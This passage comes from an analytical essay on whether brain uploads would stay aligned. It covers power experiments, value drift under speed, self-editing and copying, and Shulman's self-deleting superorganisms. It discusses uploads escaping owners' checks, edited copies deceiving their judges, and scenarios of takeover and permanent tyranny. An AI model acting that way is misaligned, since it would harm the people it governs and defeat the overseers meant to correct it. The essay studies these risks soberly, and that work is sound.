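A change in circumstances could make the same person dangerous. Suppose an act would benefit someone by 10 units and harm other people by 100. The person gives harm to others a weight of 0.05, so it bothers them as much as losing 5 units themselves. They also expect a 40% chance of a punishment that would harm them by 20, an expected penalty of 8. The act is worth 10 − 5 − 8 = −3 to them, so they refrain. If nobody can punish them, it is worth 10 − 5 = +5, so they go ahead. Their values are the same in both cases, so a test that compared the upload's values with the original's would show a perfect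 match.

This can happen even if the upload can still be punished. If the chance of punishment falls from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty is 4 and the act is worth +1. With no penalty, a person who gives others a weight of w refrains only when the harm is more than 1/w times the gain, or more than 20 times at a weight of 0.05. Someone who gives others four times that weight, 0.2, would refuse the act in the example but would still accept one whose harm to others was four times the gain.

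*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly warns that an emulated brain may be less moral than the physical one because its environment and abilities will be so different.

The calculation assumes that a large enough gain would outweigh anyone's conscience, which is unfair to many people. Some would never steal from a blind shopkeeper, however much money was in the till and even if there were no penalty. An upload of such a person might be much safer than the calculation suggests, provided that the rule held when the stakes were far higher than any the original had faced. The calculation also leaves out a danger unrelated to selfishness. Dearnaley thinks a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become "a micromanaging prescriptive autocrat", someone who cares about everyone and is sure of knowing what is best for them.

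The weakest premise is that uploads could escape the checks. In some ways an upload would be easier to police than a person, because whoever owns its computers can pause it and record everything it does. One of Dearnaley's readers suggested that people could power down uploads that made trouble, or copy them less often. That would work unless the upload controls its own hardware or the owner wants it to do harm.

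### Wyeth's case for trusting a copy

Cole Wyeth starts from a more hopeful thought in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. If someone scanned his brain and ran the copy faster, he believes the copy would be more capable than he is and would still be on his side. Both of them would want to protect his family and prevent a global catastrophe. He gives two versions of the claim:

- **Weak upload sufficiency:** a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
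- **Strong upload sufficiency:** near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible. The emulation might even act entirely on the wishes its original had before the upload, and give its own welfare no special weight.

Wyeth is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong version is roughly true of some people but not of others. He applies the weak version even to an upload that has gained control of the world. He expects it to guard its original carefully, try to improve her life, and never want any successor to harm her. But he thinks torture could turn almost any upload against its original, and an upload that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. If an original forced her copy to work constantly for no reward, the copy might also plot to take over her life.

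Wyeth's evidence is mostly his own sense of how he would feel. He says he has never seen a solid argument against weak upload sufficiency, so he doesn't defend it at length. The claim is plausible, since most people care about their past and future selves, but nobody has had to share a life with a copy. Even the strong version covers only how an upload would treat its original. An upload might give its original's losses a weight of 0.9 and a stranger's 0.05, and the calculation for the stranger would then be the same as before.

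Wyeth accepts this. He doesn't believe in "human values" as something an agent could be aligned with, and he advocates only alignment between one agent and one person. People want incompatible things. If one neighbour wants houses on a field and another wants a meadow, no agent can satisfy both. Anyone who claims an agent serves both has to say how it should weigh their wishes, and people disagree about that too. A single person's wishes at least give the agent something definite to serve.

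This is a good objection to the idea that all humans share one set of values for a machine to follow, but a much weaker reason to give up on alignment with people in general. An agent can keep its promises to both neighbours, leave their property alone and accept the council's decision about the field without having a complete theory of how to weigh their wishes. Ordinary decent people do this all the time, and it is most of what anyone would ask of an upload.

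Wyeth considers three kinds of people who seem aligned with others without being copies of them. Altruists, he says, usually still care most about themselves, though he accepts that a truly selfless one might be a counterexample. Parents shape their children's values as well as serving them. Close friends are partly aligned, but he thinks this is because each carries a detailed mental model of the other, which is a little like running an emulation. These are reasonable doubts about perfect alignment, but people are still often somewhat aligned with many others at once.

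Some of Wyeth's readers worried more about people whose uploads would be loyal only to themselves. One described a charming chief executive who seemed to give other people no moral value. The same reader's ancestors were free to worship as they chose, but emigrated because they wanted communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. The reader would consider an AI perfectly aligned with either the executive or those ancestors a threat to humanity's existence, and thought at least one person alive would recreate Hell if they had the power.

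Wyeth replied that he would upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some of them turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Here he concedes a good deal to Dearnaley, because everyone's safety would then depend on uploads being able to restrain one another, which they can do only if none of them gets too far ahead.

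Another reader doubted that this balance would last, because large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and uploading would allow larger differences than ever. A third asked why the first uploads, once they had power, would upload anyone else. Wyeth said that if he were among them, he would probably upload many of his fellow members of the rationalist community and would not take sole control. He may well be sincere, but everyone outside the first group would have to rely on his word.

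### When "my" refers to two people

Philosophers call a value indexical if it refers to the person who holds it, as in "my family" or "my life". A perfect copy would describe its indexical values in the same words as the original, but some of those words would refer to someone else. Suppose Ana has a daughter and a half-finished mathematical proof, and a scan produces an upload of her without killing her.

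| What Ana wanted before the scan | What happens when there are two of her |
|---|---|
| My daughter should be happy | Both want the same thing |
| I want to bring up my daughter | Each wants to be the one who does it |
| Someone should finish this proof | Both want the same thing |
| I want to finish this proof myself | Each wants to finish it first |
| I want to stay alive | They conflict if only one of them can |

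As with Hanson's painting, a more accurate scan would not help, but affection between the two might. If each gave the other's losses a weight of 0.9, taking a house worth 10 from the other would bring a net gain of only 1, and the unpleasantness of a quarrel might prevent it. At a weight of 0.05, the net gain would be 9.5.

Wyeth recognizes the problem and uses himself as an example. He wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and he wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else solved them. For uploading to serve someone like him, their values have to be "re-centred" on the emulation, so that its achievements count as theirs. He thinks this would work for him to a substantial degree but could fail for people whose values are highly indexical. One reader gave the example of people who want to be powerful themselves and don't care whether a copy of them is.

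Ana's situation couldn't arise with today's destructive scans, because the upload would have no living original to be loyal to. It would presumably still love the same daughter. Conflicts would instead arise among copies of the upload, which would all remember being her mother. Dearnaley warns that uploads wouldn't be aligned with each other, and this could be true even of uploads of the same person.

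### How people behave when punishment is unlikely

Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York had a small version of the freedom that worries Dearnaley, because immunity protected them from having to pay parking fines. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats had accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in five years. When the city gained the power to take away their parking permits, violations fell by about 98%. A drop that large within a few months was almost certainly due to the new penalty rather than to better consciences. But diplomats from some countries, including Norway and Sweden, had no unpaid tickets even while they were immune.

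Elected officials also respond to the risk of losing their jobs. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied government audits and found that Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their final term. The two economists tried to rule out other possible explanations for some of the gap, such as voters having already removed the worst first-term mayors or experienced mayors knowing better ways to steal.

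Rulers with no effective checks are closer to a superhuman upload. Dearnaley says that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, but he offers no data and admits that autocrats may be "a biased sample". People usually become autocrats by wanting power badly and being ruthless enough to take it, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a conscientious scientist would do if given power.

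Leopold II partly avoids this problem because he ruled two countries at the same time. In Belgium he was a constitutional king restrained by a parliament. In the Congo Free State he had almost no legal limits, and his agents used forced labour, hostages and mutilation to collect rubber. Selection can't explain this contrast, but the checks on his power may not fully explain it either, since he probably cared far less about the Congolese than about Belgians. An upload could likewise care far more about some people than others.

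### Experiments that hand out power at random

Experimenters can give people power at random, so that those who get it are no more ambitious than those who don't. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports such an experiment with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were appointed leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and their followers, who were sitting in the same room.

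By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to give every follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by reducing the followers' combined total by 60. The researchers gave some leaders three followers instead of one, and gave some the extra option of gaining 150 points by reducing the followers' combined total by 180.

Four years later, *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues) reported an experiment with the same choices and analysed the decisions of 149 leaders. The table's first column gives a statistical model's estimates of the share of leaders who made a selfish choice, and the second gives the raw percentages.

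| Leader's situation | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, no extra option | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, no extra option | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, extra option | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, extra option | 78% | 47% |

Both teams found that leaders with the extra option were more selfish, but having more followers made leaders more selfish only in the first experiment. Even the effect of the extra option is a little fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders from sessions too small to guarantee anonymity.

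Giurge's leaders were less selfish overall, perhaps because they had worked through three moral dilemmas just before deciding. That explanation is less convincing because moral reminders don't reliably improve behaviour. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 attempts to repeat a famous experiment on such reminders, with 5,786 participants, and found that the reminders did not reduce cheating.

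It is also unclear that power changed anyone's values in these experiments, since more power can strengthen the temptation for a leader whose character stays the same. Suppose a leader counts each point followers lose as half a point, and feels guilt worth 30 points over any unfair choice, however unfair it is. Taking 50 points when followers lose 60 is then worth 50 − 30 − 30 = −10, so the leader refuses. Taking 150 when they lose 180 is worth 150 − 90 − 30 = +30, so the same leader accepts. Having more followers can also make taking points more tempting, because taking 20 points from each of three followers may seem less cruel than taking 60 from one.

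A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Nearly all the participants had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option, and the researchers shared this result with everyone. They gave 72 of the leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and the extra option after the tenth.

Among leaders who had themselves rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with less power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power. Selfishness again rose most with the more lucrative option. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

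These results support Dearnaley's view more than Wyeth's, though not overwhelmingly. In the one-off experiments, most leaders with the least power turned down free money they could have taken anonymously, so something besides fear of punishment restrained them. But more than half of the low-power leaders in the longer experiment broke a rule they had endorsed shortly before. The participants were students playing for modest sums, and nobody knows how much further their behaviour would change if they controlled a country.

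### Whether power changes people or selects them

Psychologists have run hundreds of other experiments on power, but many are less convincing. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments, in which more than half of the attempts to vary power relied on priming. In the most common version of priming, participants write about a time they had power over someone. Many can guess what the researchers expect and may behave accordingly.

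In an online experiment with 1,632 people, Khademi and colleagues compared priming people to feel powerful with giving them real control over other people's lottery tickets. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect on two measures of risk-taking with real money at stake. Research on dishonesty has similar weaknesses. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38% of the significant ones would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

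With that caution, the broader research suggests that power has no single moral effect. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports on a review of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants. Tyler Sabey, who led the review, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have. In those studies, powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive or take bad risks. In 2024, Lamprinakos and four colleagues similarly found that power could increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it made people more confident in.

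Holding real power may also make people more careful. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 245 samples and found that people who feel powerful act more boldly. Holding real power contributed to that feeling, but it also directly made people more restrained, perhaps because some took their responsibilities seriously or knew that others were watching.

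The clearest hint that being watched matters comes from *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combined 106 results on power and helpfulness. When other people could see what participants did, power made them more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When nobody could see, power made them less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, though that estimate is only just compatible with no effect. The contrast is based on 23 results, and several entries in the published data list an estimate with the opposite sign from its range, so the exact sizes may be wrong. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to be wary of trusting an upload that can hide what it does.

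Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate how power changes people from which people seek it. The kind of person power attracts also differs from place to place. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, where more honest students were more likely to want them.

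The reason leaders behave badly affects how much an uploading project could gain by choosing the right person to copy. If it is mainly that ruthless people seek power, the project could avoid the problem by choosing someone who doesn't want power. If power changes people, a good choice would protect the project only temporarily. If power mainly frees people to do what they already wanted, the project would need to know how a candidate would behave without any checks, which a blameless life in an ordinary job can't show. The experiments chose leaders at random, so selection can't be the whole explanation, but they don't clearly show whether power changed the leaders or freed them to act on existing desires.

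### Whether a faithful upload would be safer than de novo AI

Mineault and colleagues point out that an upload is worth making if it is safer than the alternatives, even if it isn't aligned.

Eth thinks uploads would be safer than de novo AI. The first upload would inherit compassion and have roughly human intelligence, and none of the seven billion people who already had human intelligence had taken over the world. The first advanced de novo AI might be far more capable than any person from the start. Eth also expects people to want to upload someone more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology is new and the public is arguing about whom to choose. He accepts that unethical people might pay for their own uploads, and that a competitive market would select uploads for profitability instead of ethics.

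Dearnaley thinks uploading would be more dangerous than AI because he expects uploads to compete to improve themselves. A person who uploaded early and reached an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless if someone with Stalin's morals reached 10,000. Most uploads would be among the victims, since torture and thought police would work better in a virtual world than in a physical one. He also thinks an upload would be harder to make selfless than an AI, because somebody would have to persuade the upload to accept the change.

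Eth and Dearnaley are largely describing different situations:

| Situation | What restrains an upload | Who has it in mind |
|---|---|---|
| One upload of about human ability among billions of people | The law, and whoever owns its computers | Eth |
| Many uploads of similar ability | One another | Wyeth |
| One upload far more capable than everyone else | Its conscience | Dearnaley |

Eth is right about a single upload of ordinary ability, which would be about as dangerous as one more clever person. His argument from seven billion people is weaker if the upload can copy itself, because a thousand copies with the same aims may cooperate much better than a thousand strangers. The cost of hardware would limit the number of copies at first.

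Dearnaley's comparison is uneven because he assumes uploads would have no aligned AI to police them, but allows that researchers might still make AI safe. Someone who expects those researchers to fail could agree with him about human selfishness and still prefer uploading. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) expresses equal concern about uploads and AI, partly because nobody should rely on one unverified superhuman mind to make another safe.

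The weights in the earlier example also help in judging the hardest case, a mind that nobody can restrain. An AI that gives people no weight will accept any harm to them for any gain. An upload that gives them a weight of 0.05 will refuse to cause harm more than 20 times as large as its gain. It would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for some extra computers, because that harm is far more than 20 times the gain, but it could easily be willing to imprison a critic who might start a rebellion. Even a fairly selfish upload would therefore be much less likely than an indifferent AI to cause human extinction, but it might not be much less likely to become a tyrant.

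Dearnaley doesn't share the hope some people have that even a selfish upload would soon have all it wanted, because a virtual palace takes few resources to provide. Dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and they almost never retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. A person can also place negative weight on other people's welfare. Someone who hates a group gains from its members' suffering and might keep them alive to prolong it, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. So the worst human with unlimited power might be worse than an AI that wiped everyone out.

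Uploads will probably arrive after AI has overtaken people, so an upload is unlikely to be the most capable mind in the world unless governments hold AI back. One upload could end up far ahead of everyone else if a pause restricted AI but left uploads free to improve. The plan to use an upload as a guardian depends on such a lead, but uploads that work as researchers wouldn't need one.

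## Judging whether an upload's values would last under speed, copying and editing

An upload that deserved people's trust on its first day might not deserve it a subjective century later. Experience could change its values, and so could edits meant only to make it smarter. Even if no upload's values changed, those that made the most copies could outnumber the rest, until most uploads had values that few of the original volunteers shared.

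### Living through centuries in a year

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through nearly three subjective years between a supervisor's daily checks. Today's AI chips couldn't run one nearly that fast, but Hanson expects this to be the typical speed on purpose-built hardware. A ten-minute chat with an old friend would take the upload a subjective week, and if the friend paused for five seconds to think, the upload would wait 83 minutes. It could slow down to talk, but would then lose the speed that made it useful. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson predicted that the cultures of uploads running at different speeds would quickly diverge.

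Most of what researchers know about long isolation comes from prisons and from preparations for space travel. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues, who monitored them, found that two showed no signs of distress, while the two most stressed men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. Being alone seems to be harder. Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that prisoners in New York City's jails who were punished with solitary confinement were about seven times as likely as others to harm themselves. A year-long study in Colorado found much less harm, though critics dispute its methods.

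These studies measured distress more than values, and over months rather than centuries. An upload also wouldn't have to live alone. If the cost of hardware rises in proportion to speed, the machines that run one upload at 1,000 times human speed could run ten at 100 times. The ten would have company and would each live through only a century per calendar year. But their values could drift together without their noticing, since everyone they compared themselves with would be changing too.

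The evidence on how much adults change is better, though most of it is about personality. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that tested the same people more than once. Over 6.7 years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was about 0.54 among students, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Values also seem steady over short periods. Taciano Milfont and two colleagues followed several thousand New Zealanders for three years and found that people who cared more than others about a value at the start usually still did at the end.

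A crude extrapolation, multiplying by 0.74 for every 6.7 years, gives a correlation of about 0.11 after 50 years. Rodica Damian and colleagues compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans answered in high school and again 50 years later. The correlation was 0.23, about twice the prediction, even though the participants started as teenagers, whose personalities are less settled. So some part of a person's character seems to persist, and the extrapolation overstates how fast it fades.

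Nobody has lived past 122, though, so any figure for 1,000 years would be a guess. People also stay the same partly because their surroundings do. Their spouses, colleagues and neighbours expect them to behave as they always have, and an upload might lose most of these people on its first day. An upload that ran at four times human speed for a year would be much easier to predict. It would age four years, and if the emulation was faithful, its values would probably change about as much as anyone's do in four years, unless suddenly gaining power changed them more.

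Hanson expects brains to become rigid after a few subjective centuries, by analogy with other complex systems, which get worse at adapting as they age. In his 1994 essay, he also wrote that very old uploads might go mad in some unknown way, and that employers might then train only backups saved at a younger age. A rigid mind might keep its values, but it would apply them to a world it no longer understood. Restoring a backup would bring back the younger mind's values and flexibility, but it would erase everything the upload had learned since.

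### Editing a brain that nobody fully understands

To keep pace with AI, an upload would probably have to edit itself. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that this could drive it insane, because the brain's parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, without any need to tolerate upgrades. Even a shift in neurotransmitter balance can cause serious mental illness, and he expected the danger of insanity to grow as an edited brain moved further from the ordinary human design. An upload that was much cleverer than anyone else and slightly mad could threaten the whole world, for instance by building a self-improving AI.

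Yudkowsky compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building the aeroplane would be easier, and he thought that people who understood the brain well enough to upgrade it would likewise find it easier to build AI. He was right that AI would come first. He also thought AI had a safety advantage, because engineers could design it from the start to improve itself without changing its goals. That advantage hasn't appeared so far, because companies train today's models instead of writing goals into them, and nobody can guarantee what goals such a model will have after it has helped to build its successor.

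Uploads might try to get round their ignorance of the brain by breeding better versions of themselves:

1. Make many copies of an upload and change each one's brain slightly at random.
2. Give all the copies the same hard problems.
3. Keep the copies that do best, delete the rest, and repeat.

People can test random changes on copies of an upload without knowing why a change works. But the test measures only problem-solving, so a change that made a copy both cleverer and crueller would pass. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so each round would produce many confused or suffering minds. People willing to do that to copies of themselves may be the wrong people to put in charge.

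It is uncertain how much intelligence the search would add. Some children with severe epilepsy live fairly ordinary lives after surgeons remove half of the cerebrum, which shows that brains can tolerate very large changes, but not that such changes would make them more intelligent. It might also take subjective months to find out whether one copy was a better scientist than another, which would slow the search.

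A more cautious version of the plan would stop after a few rounds. These might produce an upload clever enough to work out how to improve itself safely, or to design a safe AI instead, before its values had changed much. But anyone who stopped would have to trust their rivals to stop too.

The effect of a small change in an upload's values depends on which value changes. An upload that came to care a bit more about art and a bit less about sport could still provide plenty of both once it was rich. But if it lost all concern for other people, it would have no reason to provide for them, however rich it became.

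Small risks add up over many edits. If each edit has an independent 1% chance of harming an upload's values, the chance that at least one of 100 edits does harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test that caught nine out of ten harmful edits would reduce the risk to about 0.1% per edit and 10% over 100 edits. Over 1,000 edits, the number of useful tweaks Hanson imagines, the risk would be back to about 63%.

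Real edits wouldn't be independent or equally risky. Changes to the visual system, for example, might hardly affect values. But a search could favour harmful changes, because a copy with no interest in its friends and no qualms about cheating may well get more done. If such copies made up 1% of each round and were five times as likely to win as the others, they would make up nearly 5% of the winners.

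The best defence of self-editing is that uploads would want to keep their values. A mother who loves her children would refuse a drug that made her brilliant but indifferent to them. An upload could also test an equivalent edit on a copy first, and reject it if the copy changed for the worse.

Someone still has to decide whether the edited copy has changed for the worse. If the copy decides, it will judge its new values by those same values and probably approve of them. The unedited upload could decide instead, but it may be unable to follow a smarter copy's reasoning, and the copy might deceive it. *Technology will destroy human nature* also describes how each small change makes the next one look acceptable. If each version checks only the next, the hundredth could have values that horrify the first, even though no single change alarmed anyone.

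A project could store the first version of an upload and wake a fresh copy of it to judge every later one. This would catch gradual changes much more reliably. But the first version would understand less and less of what it was judging, and it might reject good changes along with bad ones, just as a 20-year-old might be wrongly dismayed by some opinions they will hold at 50. Biological judges would also struggle to follow a much cleverer upload. The method would work best for a few modest edits, made slowly, by a project with no rival close behind.

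### How copying changes a population

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which uploads always face close competition. Whenever a job pays more than it costs to run another upload, someone makes another copy, and wages fall until copying is no longer profitable. Hanson told io9 that each wage would cover the hardware, a share of the training, and whatever extra it took to get two productive uploads to compete for the job.

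If hardware costs $10 an hour, training a lawyer costs $1 million, and each copy works for 10,000 hours, training adds $100 to the hourly cost of a single copy. Spread over 1,000 copies, it adds 10 cents, so the wage can fall from $110 to $10.10. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing and 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

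When margins are that thin, small differences determine who gets copied. Suppose a lineage, meaning all the copies of one person, makes up 1% of the population and grows 10% more than the others in every round of copying. The ratio of its members to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1.1ⁿ to 99 after n rounds, so the lineage makes up half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, after about 48 rounds.

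| Rounds of copying | Lineage's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 96 | 99% |

If each round took a month, the lineage would need four years to go from 1% to half. No upload has to change its values for this to happen, so a test that compared every upload with its original could show perfect fidelity while the population as a whole took on the values of whoever was copied most. A project would gain little by choosing conscientious volunteers if a rival's less scrupulous volunteers were slightly more productive.

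Hanson expects the most successful uploads to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, often married and religious, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. But he also argued in 1994 that selection would begin with the few capable people willing to work for the least, and that investors would speed it up by lending to those with the most extreme and pliable values. He expected uploads that copied themselves just because they liked having copies around to eventually lose to those that invested for the long term, and spending on "frills" that didn't pay for themselves to disappear.

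Attitudes to death would change too. An upload that works for eight hours and is then deleted uses a third as much computer time per working hour as one that rests for the other 16 hours of the day, so selection would favour people who regard deletion as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought that Hanson's logic had bleaker implications. Employers who could choose a tiny number of people to copy would choose the most robot-like, humble workaholics with hardly any life of their own. In a follow-up for Econlib (2016) a month later, he predicted that most uploads would effectively be slaves, because biological people would control the first copies and feel little sympathy for them. Hanson thinks slavery would bring little profit when wages are already near subsistence. That would give employers little reason to own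 workers, but they could still prefer docile ones. Docile uploads would be safe for their employers, but everyone else's safety would depend on whether those employers were decent people.

Cheaper AI would weaken the pressure Hanson describes, but it wouldn't end selection. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies a similar argument to AI workers and finds it highly plausible that human wages will fall below subsistence in the long run. If uploads then depended on customers who specifically wanted a human, selection might favour charm over honesty or hard work.

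### What competition might take away

Some of what people value most may not help anyone compete. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom imagined uploads giving up humour, love, games and art because work paid better. People use some of these activities partly to show their intelligence or loyalty, but uploads might prove such qualities more easily by letting others inspect their minds. In another of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules until nobody conscious is left. Bostrom has compared such a world to a "Disneyland without children", because there would be no one to enjoy its technological marvels.

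*Technology will destroy human nature* compares uploads to viral RNA in a 1960s experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA into a test tube with everything needed to copy it. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell, so strands that lost unnecessary sections multiplied faster. After 74 transfers to fresh tubes, the RNA had lost more than four-fifths of its length. Uploads would also no longer need some of what evolution gave people, such as an appetite for food, and competition might remove much more.

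A mind is harder to trim than a strand of RNA, and Hanson expects the brain's complexity to protect the main human capacities, although uploads might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He thinks the features that support social life would be among the last to be lost. His argument is stronger for the early years of uploading than for the distant future, because it depends on people not yet knowing how to redesign a brain.

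Uploads who worked without leisure wouldn't necessarily be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers not to assume that an upload would feel as they themselves would if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to Bostrom's book, notes that employers would probably select people who like work, and that uploads would avoid some current causes of unhappiness, such as injury. But even if the uploads were content, they could have lost most of what the original volunteers cared about.

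Selection also gives uploads little reason to be generous to biological people. Hanson expects biological people to live on their investments, much like today's pensioners, whom workers rarely rob. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic and suggests that far cleverer uploads would find a way to take the income. The comparison with pensioners is also weak because workers have a selfish reason to protect pensions, since they expect to grow old, whereas uploads don't expect to become biological people.

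### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might also produce uploads whose values hardly drift at all. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the superorganism, a group of related uploads whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. It would work like this:

1. The group saves an upload's state regularly and identifies the moment when it was most productive, when it was rested, alert and not yet bored.
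2. When a short task comes up, the group starts a copy from that saved moment.
3. The copy finishes the task, perhaps in less than an hour, and the group deletes it.
4. A fresh copy, just as alert as the last one, takes over the hardware for the next task.

If a job requires preparation, one copy can study for it first, and the group can save that copy as the new starting point. Shulman thinks this method could multiply output several times for quick tasks. The group could also improve its training by teaching thousands or millions of copies with different methods, keeping the best copies and deleting the others.

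The method also starts every copy with the same motives and loyalties, so the group can test one saved state exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of its software, instead of testing each copy. It then deletes each copy before experience has time to change it much. In the earlier example, a faulty learning rule reduced an upload's patience by a tenth of a unit a day. If the group deleted every copy after an hour, that rule would reduce each copy's patience by at most about 0.004 units.

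Most people would probably object to being deleted every hour, but the group needs only a few who don't. Some people think survival depends on psychological continuity, so they might not mind losing an hour while an almost identical copy carried on. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. People who express such views in a questionnaire might change their minds just before deletion, but the group could test for that too.

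Even identical copies can compete, as Ana's might over her daughter, so the members of a superorganism have to put the group ahead of themselves. Shulman points out that even a self-centred upload has a reason to encourage this among its future copies. If it makes two copies and cares equally about both, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market, because when wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage lets a group outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned them might soon fall behind one that didn't. Superorganisms could also be more willing to fight. He imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would dread such a victory, but a superorganism's members might think it no worse than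 routine deletions, since the group could replace them as it built new hardware.

### Why stable values could make tyranny permanent

A dictator with a superorganism would have soldiers and officials who never changed their minds. Copies of one carefully tested upload could staff the army, the police and the civil service, and guard every resident individually. The dictator could restore each copy to the same saved state every hour, before it had time to lose heart. Dictatorships now weaken partly because people die or waver. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. On 9 November 1989 the East German officer Harald Jäger, facing a huge crowd at his Berlin checkpoint, gave up and opened the border on his own authority.

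Shulman recognises this danger, but points out that the same police force could defend a liberal constitution, ban weapons of mass destruction or monitor treaties between rival states. It could also end the competition that Bostrom fears. The outcome would depend on the values in the saved state and on who chose it, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. John Newton captained slave ships in his twenties and campaigned against the slave trade in his sixties. A group that kept restoring him to the age of 25 would have prevented value drift, including the change that led him to oppose the trade.

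A group's values might also change a good deal before the group fixed them in place. Shulman accepts that competition would push superorganisms to adopt edits that raised output, even at some risk to sanity or values. He fears that uploads could end up with quite inhuman values before they brought the competition under control.

An upload also can't stay useful for long without learning. After ten years of restarts from the same saved state, a copy would know nothing about those ten years unless someone briefed it before every task. The group could update the saved state, but 100 updates with a month of study in each would add more than eight years of experience, during which the upload's values could drift. Identical copies would also have identical weaknesses, so a lie that fooled one guard would probably fool all of them.

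Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain and that coordination often doesn't need them. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty mainly in small groups, more in teams than in nations. Hanson suspects that values are mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, whereas Shulman seems to assume that engineers could store them in a small file and give every worker the same one. If Hanson is right, workers who adapted to different jobs would develop different values, and a group would have to keep finding and correcting the differences.

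Restarting everyone from one saved state avoids that problem but gives up specialised skill. If copies of an all-round upload score 80 at each of ten jobs and a specialist in each job scores 100, the specialists produce 25% more. There may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. With a 25% advantage in every round of copying, specialists could grow from 1% of the population to half in about 21 rounds.

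Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values. Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Superorganisms would need property law anyway, to stop other groups from stealing or enslaving their members. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate a little more easily, but he sees no reason why this would produce a single group that runs the world.

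His reply is more convincing about companies than about police forces. A company that insisted on all-round uploads would lose business to competitors that used specialists, but a ruler might accept guards who were 20% less capable if they would never rebel. Contracts need enforcement too, especially against a copy that agreed in the morning to end that evening but then changed its mind. Whoever enforced them would be tempted to use officers that nobody could bribe or persuade, and a superorganism could supply as many of those as the hardware could run.

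## Weighing the effect of upload research on AI risk

Research on uploading could change the risk from AI long before anyone runs an upload. It might lead to trustworthy uploads that help make AI safe, or it might stall after teaching AI developers how brains learn. Bostrom weighs these possibilities in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and is doubtful about promoting uploading.

### Bostrom's doubts

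Supporters hope that people would understand uploads better than AI because they have long experience of human minds. Bostrom finds this plausible for an unmodified upload. But knowing what a person can do isn't enough to predict how they will behave after an edit that makes them much smarter. Bostrom thought competent programmers might instead design an AI that was understandable at every stage, which AI companies haven't managed so far.

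He also doubts that uploads would reliably inherit human motives, and isn't sure that even a perfect copy of an exceptionally good person would behave well if offered control of the world.

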